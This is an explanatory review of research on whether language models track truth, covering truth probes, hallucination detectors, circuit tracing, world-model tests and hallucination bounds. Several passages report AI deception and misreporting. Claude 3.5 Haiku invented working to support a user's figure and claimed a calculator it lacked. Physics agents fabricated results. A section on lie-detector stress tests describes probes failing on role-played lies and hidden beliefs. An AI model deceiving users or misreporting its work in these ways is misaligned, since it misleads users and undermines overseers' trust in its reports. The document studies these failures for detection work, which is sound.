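Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by altering the signal and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two statements about Spanish words, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to label. When the third statement was false, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that it would shift the average false statement to the average true one. When the statement was true, they subtracted the direction.

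They measured the effect with D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE:

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that nothing happened, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. If D were normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the change raised it from −0.8 to 0.56, the effect would be 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. The same formula works in reverse for true statements. With directions learned from cities and negated cities, the effects on Spanish words were:

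| How the probe found its direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, a standard classifier | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, but in the smaller model, the direction found by one probe changed the answers far more than the direction found by the other. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model relies on what the probe found.

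These strong effects are hard to reconcile with the view that truth plays no part in what a model outputs. They are harder to interpret, however, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. This may be because likely statements about Spanish words are nearly always true, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among their open questions. Their task also asked the model to judge whether a given statement was true. A model could use a truth signal for that task without using it to answer an ordinary question.

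### Right answers that a model does not give

In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) reported that activations in LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) later studied answers to ordinary questions to find where in an answer the difference is clearest. Using ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found the strongest signal at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

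They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe scored 0.71 when it read the last token of the whole response and 0.85 when it read the answer itself.

They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. This made little difference on questions the model usually answered correctly. On questions it usually got wrong, or where it was divided between a right and a wrong answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The model's activations distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones, even though the model was not more likely to produce it.

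Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override mechanisms favouring truth. Another possibility is that the model can recognise a correct answer more easily than it can produce one, as a person who can't recall a name will often recognise it on hearing it. The probe reads the activations after the model has written its answer, so it may be detecting this recognition. On either explanation, the model registers something about truth that its answer does not reflect.

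The signal also transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one kind of task usually did no better on another than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. It carried over mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that directions separating correct from incorrect answers depend on the task and do not transfer. These results count against a single central register of truth, but a functional regard for truth does not need one, just as a person may be good at spotting wrong dates but not wrong proofs.

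Confident errors are more worrying because users would find them the most convincing, and they are also harder to detect from a model's activations. Orgad and colleagues grouped questions by how the model's 30 answers to each were distributed, then trained probes to tell the groups apart from the activations. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 on questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

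### Predicting what it can answer

A model that registered which questions it can answer could avoid many hallucinations without judging whether any statement is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters register this.

In one experiment, researchers had a model propose an answer to a question, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. This measure helped separate right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and story completion, and did so better in larger models. The models tended to give their own answers too high a probability of being true. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question improved its judgement.

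In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, the chance that they would answer correctly. Models trained this way on trivia could also distinguish the mathematics and programming problems they could solve from those they could not, but their probabilities were often badly off on these new subjects. To check whether the models had simply learned which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge in addition to a general sense of which questions are hard.

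### Semantic entropy, worked on one question

A single answer about Tomas Wrede's birthday did not show how unsure the model was, but asking again does. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, in *Nature*) uses repeated answers to measure this uncertainty.

One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. The model they describe sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says G12D, a different mutation. Their procedure has three steps.

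1. The software asks the question ten times, drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities.
2. It sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "It targets KRAS G12C" and "The target is the G12C mutant of KRAS" therefore count as one answer.
3. It computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups, where P(c) is the share of answers in group *c*: −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

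As an invented example, suppose six of ten answers say G12C and four say G12D. The semantic entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, even in different words, and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Answers about Wrede's birthday would usually score at or near that maximum, and answers about Einstein's would score 0. A high score is a reason to withhold or flag the answer.

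Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false question, and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's activations. The grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the software treated these as different answers and wrongly reported a fabrication.

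The method catches only arbitrary errors, which change from one sampled answer to the next. If a model repeats the myth about the brain ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such consistent errors. They still take its success as a sign that models hold more information about their own ignorance than earlier tests had shown. But that information is spread over many possible answers, and the researchers needed outside software to collect it.

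### The circuit that decides whether to answer

None of these experiments explains why a chatbot says "I don't know" about one person and invents a fact about another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute trained to imitate them. The researchers then look for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable thing, and draw a graph of how these strengthen or weaken one another on a given prompt.

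The first test used a name the model did not recognise, Michael Batkin. Without the usual user-assistant conversation format, Haiku completed the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Asked in the usual format which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The graph for that reply contained two competing paths. Features for sport promoted naming one, while a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology more strongly.

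The conversation format activates the "can't answer" features whatever the question, so Haiku declines by default and answers only if something overrides this. Other features, which respond to unfamiliar names, strengthen the tendency to decline.

Michael Jordan's name activates features for a known person and a known answer. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which allows the model to answer "basketball".

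The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty. Not all the results fit the account. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the graph probably shows only part of the mechanism.

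This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the answer. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. Because the model had plenty of information about Karpathy, the "known" features were weakly active, and they suppressed the features that would have led it to decline. Once Haiku had begun to answer, it produced a title that suited a researcher in his field. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper.

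So the switch responds to familiarity with the person, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact the user asked for. This resembles Marcus's picture of a form with slots, since the model put a plausible title in the slot for a paper. But Marcus's account does not explain the circuit that stopped the same model from filling the slot for Batson. The switch's response to familiarity also suggests that hallucinations should be common about people who are well known for something other than what the user asks about, though one citation and one traced failure are too little evidence to show how common.

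### Neurons that predict hallucination

Related research has focused on neurons, the individual units of a network. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, across a range of situations. Altering those neurons changed how readily the model complied with requests it should have resisted. The same neurons already predicted hallucination in the base models, so they must have formed during pretraining.

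The link with compliance fits the Haiku findings, in which a fabrication was partly a failure to decline. The idea of a few special neurons has less support. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the search with several models and datasets. The neurons did predict hallucination, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones did. But the selection method keeps as few neurons as it can, so it keeps one from any group that carries the same information and drops the rest. Other neurons would have worked just as well, and no single neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The method therefore finds a sample from a broad pattern of activity that partly changes with the subject.

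### Stress tests of 2026

A truth signal should persist when a model deliberately says something false. Researchers who want to catch deceptive AI systems have tested this, and their results are also evidence about whether probes track truth.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told three models to play characters who deny well-established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The failures were worst when the researchers compared right and wrong answers given by the same character. A probe can look good on a mixture of characters just by detecting which one is speaking, and this comparison removes that shortcut.

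*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) covers the widest range of models, with 31 downloadable models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt led a model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, which suggests that the earlier results were not limited to small models. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, after confirming those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that show up in such reasoning.

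One possible reason for such failures, which Anthropic mentions, is that researchers often train detectors on lies they wrote themselves or took from elsewhere, and these may produce different activations from lies the model comes up with. If so, some of the failures are due to the probes, and the models may register more than the probes can find. A better probe for falsehood would still miss deception that involves no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports that some models reliably misled people in this way.

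### How models fare on the functional test

LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion or more parameters register what is likely to be true for short, uncontroversial statements, including negated ones. Several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters do so for their own answers, within one type of task. The evidence does not extend to cases where truth and common belief diverge, and the signal is weak for errors that a model makes consistently. Mácha's view that models have no representation of truth is too strong for the cases where they register it, but may still be right about the others.

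**Letting this affect what the model says.** Adding or removing a truth direction changed LLaMA-2's verdicts, and changing the "known answer" features made Haiku fabricate or decline. Both models meet this condition to some extent. Models clearly failed it in the 30-answer experiment, where they mostly gave a different answer even though the right one could be found. In Karpathy's case, an internal signal did affect the answer, but it was the wrong signal.

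**Revising an answer when shown evidence** is the ability with the least support from inside the network. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's predicted chance of answering correctly rose when they gave it a relevant document, although they had trained it only on questions with no added material. The prediction also responded sensibly to good and bad hints on mathematics problems. Both findings are about the model's confidence and don't show whether its answers would improve.

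Haiku did worse in another part of the 2025 study. The researchers gave it a calculation that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out, and told it that the user had got 4 for the final result. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Haiku worked backwards and reported a cosine of 0.8. When they changed the user's figure, the reported cosine changed to match. When the calculation instead used a square root that Haiku could compute, it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. It may be reasonable for Haiku to trust the user on a calculation it cannot do, but not to invent working that supports the user's figure. Without any hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but said their method might have missed something.

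## Are a model's answers consistent with each other and with one picture of the world?

A truth probe examines one statement at a time, so it cannot show whether a model's statements fit together. Critics who say language models have no regard for coherence could mean any of three failures.

Fluency is the smooth connection of sentences within one text. Pretraining improves it directly, and researchers can measure it by the probability a model gives to text that people wrote. Logical consistency is agreement among separate answers, which researchers measure by asking related questions in separate conversations and counting contradictions. Having a world model is more demanding, because all the answers about some part of the world must come from a single internal picture, so that changing a detail of the picture changes every answer that depends on it. Researchers test for this by looking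 for the picture inside the network or by setting unfamiliar tasks that would be easy with such a picture.

Fluency can hide the other failures. In an account of Galileo teaching Aristotle, every sentence can follow naturally from the one before, even though Aristotle died centuries before Galileo was born. Consistency can also mislead, because a model that had memorised a thousand answers about Manhattan might never contradict itself on those, yet have no map for working out a new one.

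Inconsistent answers also can't all be true. If a model answers yes to both a question and its negation, a tester knows that one answer is false, even without knowing which one.

### Probabilities that do not add up

The probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false must add up to one. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applied this rule to 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about a statement and the other about its negation. It took the probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, from the first token of each answer. The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.293 on average, and by more than 0.1 in 66.5% of pairs. For Jev, a system built for making decisions, the average difference was 0.064.

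An error of that size can be expensive. Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding ask a model for the chance of rain and get 0.70. Asked separately for the chance that it stays dry, the model says 0.59. (These numbers are invented, but the total misses one by 0.29, close to Qwen's average.) A tent costs $500 and would prevent $1,000 of damage if it rained. The expected gain from hiring it is:

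using the first answer: 0.70 × $1,000 − $500 = $200

using the second answer: (1 − 0.59) × $1,000 − $500 = −$90

Whether the couple should hire the tent depends on how they worded the question. If they treated the probabilities as fair prices for bets, they would pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $59 for one worth $100 if it doesn't, and so lose $29 whatever the weather. Dividing both probabilities by 1.29 would make them add up to one, but it wouldn't make them accurate. A model could pass this test by answering 0.5 to every question, though its answers would be useless.

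The result also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. When they took Qwen's probabilities from its written answers, the probabilities of a statement and its negation missed a sum of one by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev. But Qwen's two probabilities were both above 0.5 or both below it in 57 pairs, compared with 32 for Jev. In 70.1% of cases, the probability in Qwen's answer was 0.95 or 0.05, so some of its apparent consistency may come from reusing two figures that add up to one.

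People's probability judgements break the same rules. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that the answers varied most when their average was in the middle of the range, a pattern also found in people. One theory is that people reason by the rules of probability but with random noise. If something similar is true of language models, a model whose probabilities don't add up may still have an underlying estimate, which its answers reflect with some noise.

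Models may also express uncertainty in words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026) had 19 models turn eleven expressions of uncertainty into numbers and tested whether the translation worked in both directions. The most advanced models were consistent. However, models tended to attach higher probabilities than people do to words such as "unlikely", so a reader who takes these words in their ordinary sense would underestimate the risk.

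### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In their main experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained a model on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave the model the description and had it supply the name, the right name was no more likely than random words. A database with one record linking the film to its director could supply either one given the other.

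*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most things come up rarely in text, however much of it there is. In the same study, models also trained on text with the word order reversed but names left intact did far better on reversal tasks.

The reversal curse also depends on how a network learns from text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A different method of fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Both models are transformers, so the curse comes from left-to-right training rather than the transformer itself. It affects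 facts a network learns during training, not facts it reads in a prompt.

### Good routes on an impossible map

Board games gave researchers an early way to look for world models, because the true state of the game is always known. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Li and colleagues trained transformers, known as Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board. The networks learned to predict legal moves, and a probe could recover the board position from their activations.

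Legal moves are weaker evidence than they seem that a model tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal choice. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

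They therefore tested whether a network gives the same answers when two histories lead to the same situation. Their main example was a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They turned taxi rides into lists of directions, such as "north, north-east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering.

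All three networks did well on the usual tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. But when two routes ended at the same intersection with the same destination, the networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. On a measure of consistency in such cases, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50.

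Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. Occasional random errors did not seem to explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with such errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

The networks also produced fewer valid routes when forced to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%.

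Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. Editing the activations showed that the network used this map to choose turns. When they changed the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to its destination, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from there in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead.

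The network's errors came from tracking its position incorrectly. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Its training included very few long rides that were still far from their destination. On such rides, the pattern for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that exists only at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the pattern for the correct position, the share of rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for treating equivalent routes alike rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so incorrect tracking may not be the whole explanation.

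The networks trained on shortest paths are a different matter. This table combines the behavioural results of Vafa and colleagues with the internal measurements of Beckmann and colleagues:

| Training rides | Score for treating equivalent routes alike | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | Intersections readable from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
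| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The network that gave the best directions had the least accurate map of the city. Its training rides contained only efficient routes, so it could predict them well without learning how the rest of the city fits together. Vafa and colleagues' tests of Othello-GPT showed the same contrast. The version trained on artificial games recognised equivalent positions well and coped with forced moves, but the version trained on championship games did neither.

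Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set but not after the other. It scored 0.21 on the measure used for the taxi routes, and the best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

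### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipse and applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits would get as far as Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

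They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the software returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the other four samples gave a different formula, none of them Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

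Vafa and colleagues again got a nonsensical law when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. This makes it less likely that the first law was nonsensical only because the paths of light planets around a heavy sun reveal little about the planets' masses.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. The range of each coordinate was divided into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, a network given the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. A network given only the last two positions represented the force with an R² of about 0.999.

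The network that saw more past positions learned a coherent model of orbits, but it was Kepler's rather than Newton's. It also predicted better, so training for prediction alone did not favor the deeper theory. The researchers helped the other network learn Newton's model by limiting its input to two positions, which they knew were enough to predict the next one under Newton's laws. With so little data, the network could hardly fit an ellipse and had to compute the acceleration.

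Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in the training data of commercial language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets at 450 points in each of five solar systems. They also gave the strength of the force at ten of those points and asked the models to predict it at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model that could state the law might still have failed to recognise that it applied.

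### Defining a concept and misapplying it

In Marcus's chess example, ChatGPT tried a move that it had correctly called illegal. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models fail in this way. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

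Mancoridis and colleagues then had the models apply the concepts that the models had defined correctly. The models failed in 40% of cases both when producing an example and when editing one. When deciding whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the score so that guessing would count as 1.

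In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it said that the word did not rhyme. To measure how common such contradictions are, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge which it was. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time. The rate was about 1.5% for o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering.

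Reasoning helped less with applying a concept. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the seven models at recognising examples, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which is from the same company but does not reason at length before answering.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people's misunderstandings are more consistent than models'. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They think a person who can define a concept can normally use it. But they did not test people on the tasks, and they admit that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has applied it a few times. When they counted a model as knowing a concept only if it had also applied the concept correctly several times, it did only modestly better on further questions.

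More recent tests found a similar gap on harder tasks. *PRBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents often showed a strong understanding of the method and wrote complete programs but got the wrong numbers. They sometimes made up plausible results without computing them. In *TempoBench* (2025), advanced models got 75% to 96% of the steps right when simulating a system, but at most 66.1% of the conditions they named as causes of an outcome were correct.

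### Systematic and random errors

A model that gives a wrong answer may give it every time or only sometimes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is random.

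Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model chooses A in 24 of 30 attempts and B in the other six. Each answer is written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and its error is the squared distance from the right answer. A wrong choice has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The model's average answer is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The variance is the remaining 0.32. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the average error, which is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. If the model chose B in 24 attempts and A in six, the error-incoherence would be 0.2.

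Taking the most common of several answers would give A in the first case and B in the second, where the user would be more confident in a mistake. Semantic entropy has the same limit.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more random than shorter ones, although about as accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced the randomness.

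Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors that were random fell on easy questions but stayed level or grew on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked various humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. The ones judged more intelligent were also judged more incoherent. The survey measured people's impressions, but it suggests that they don't think only machines are inconsistent.

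Error-incoherence is not the same as contradiction. A model that always gave the same two incompatible answers to two related questions would score 0.

### Many partial rules or one imperfect model

One interpretation of these experiments is that networks learn many partial rules, each good enough for the cases it came from, and have no underlying model of the world. The changing laws of gravity fit this view, as does another result from Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks had kept the information they needed to predict a move but lost some other details of the board.

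The other interpretation is that networks build imperfect models of the world, which improve with scale and reasoning. The random-walk network's map is strong evidence that networks can build such models. Even the Othello networks had learned something general about the board. After fine-tuning, a transformer pretrained on Othello could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

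The two interpretations may describe stages of the same process. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller random-walk network during training. It first learned to group intersections by the turns they allowed, which is a partial rule, and only later learned to distinguish intersections within each group. The grouping remained useful afterwards because if the network mistook one intersection for another in the same group, its next turn was still legal.

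There is better evidence that reasoning makes models more consistent than that scale does. In Mancoridis and colleagues' test, models that reason at length contradicted themselves less, though they still often misapplied the concepts they had defined. Among the random-walk networks, smaller ones made fewer impossible turns than the largest. The language models tested on the seating puzzles and the definitions date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates may be out of date.

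Training data made the largest difference in the taxi experiments. Random walks cover a city thoroughly, whereas efficient routes leave out most of it. Human writing may be more like the efficient routes, since people seldom write down the obvious or explore every consequence of a fact. If so, a language model could learn to write well about a subject without learning how its facts fit together. A different kind of network trained on the same text could have the same weakness. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer and four other kinds of network on Othello, and all five tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves.

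## Why training on text produces false statements about rare facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that for some kinds of fact, a system that predicts text well will also generate falsehoods, whatever its design. Researchers can estimate the rate of these falsehoods by counting how often each fact appears in the training text.

### Facts without a pattern

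Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A network that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong. Arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, can't be worked out from a rule. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. A model that has read many such sentences can predict that "sandwich" or "salad" will follow "tuna", which is useful in a phone keyboard. But if the model writes such sentences itself, nearly all of them will be false, because it can describe far more lunches than people have actually eaten.

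The proof depends on calibration, which here applies to whole pieces of information, however the model words them. If half the lunches people write about tomorrow are missing from the training text, a calibrated model gives about half of its probability for lunches to ones absent from that text. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, so it spreads that probability over both, and most of it goes to false ones.

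### Estimating what the training text left out

Nobody can count the facts that a training text omits, but the Good–Turing method estimates how often they will come up. Alan Turing devised it, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If a birdwatcher has seen forty birds, and ten were each the only one of its species she had seen, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about one in four.

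The reason is short enough to give in full. Suppose a fact has probability *p* of being the subject of any one statement. It can appear exactly once in *N* statements by taking any of the *N* places and missing the other *N* − 1, so the chance of this is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all facts and dividing by *N* gives:

(expected number of facts seen once) / N = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

Each term on the right is also the chance that a fact is absent from *N* − 1 statements and then appears in the next one. On average, the share of facts seen once therefore matches the chance that the next statement will be about a new fact. *Forking* (2026), a study of how models overfit repeated data, uses the same identity.

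Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears exactly once in the training text a monofact. Later papers also call it a singleton. In its simplest form, their result is that with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where *n* is the number of training documents. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This last assumption is the most doubtful, since anyone who knows that Alexa Wilkins is a vegetarian can rule out the tuna. Kalai and Vempala allow for some departures from it, and they accept that a model might hallucinate less about people with predictable habits.

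This version of the bound isn't useful for birthdays, because each person has only 364 wrong dates for one right one, and 300/364 is about 0.82, which is larger than most singleton shares.

### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a more general argument, which also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They compared writing a valid answer with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, and proved that a base model that is bad at judging must also be bad at writing:

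err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The terms have these meanings:

- **err** is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to a prompt drawn from the same mix as the training text.
- **|V_c|** and **|E_c|** are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a prompt *c*. The formula uses the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays, these are 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and 364.
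- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid answers drawn from the training distribution, and half are wrong answers chosen at random. The model counts as marking an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/min|E_c|, which is 1/364 for birthdays.
- **δ** measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it marks valid and the probability of those same answers in the training distribution.

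A model can misclassify an answer in two ways, and both lead it to write falsehoods. If it marks a wrong answer valid, it has given that answer a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes write it. If it marks a right answer invalid, it has given that answer very little probability, even though the answer occurs in text. A calibrated model must give the answers it marks invalid, taken together, as much probability as they have in the text. The few valid answers among them can hold only a small total probability, at most max|V_c|/min|E_c|, so the rest goes to wrong answers. The factor of 2 arises because half the answers in the judging test are valid and half are wrong.

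The proof assumes a finite set of plausible answers and a training text without errors. Errors in the text would usually lead to more false statements. The inequality applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of a text, even if it isn't a transformer or doesn't write one word at a time.

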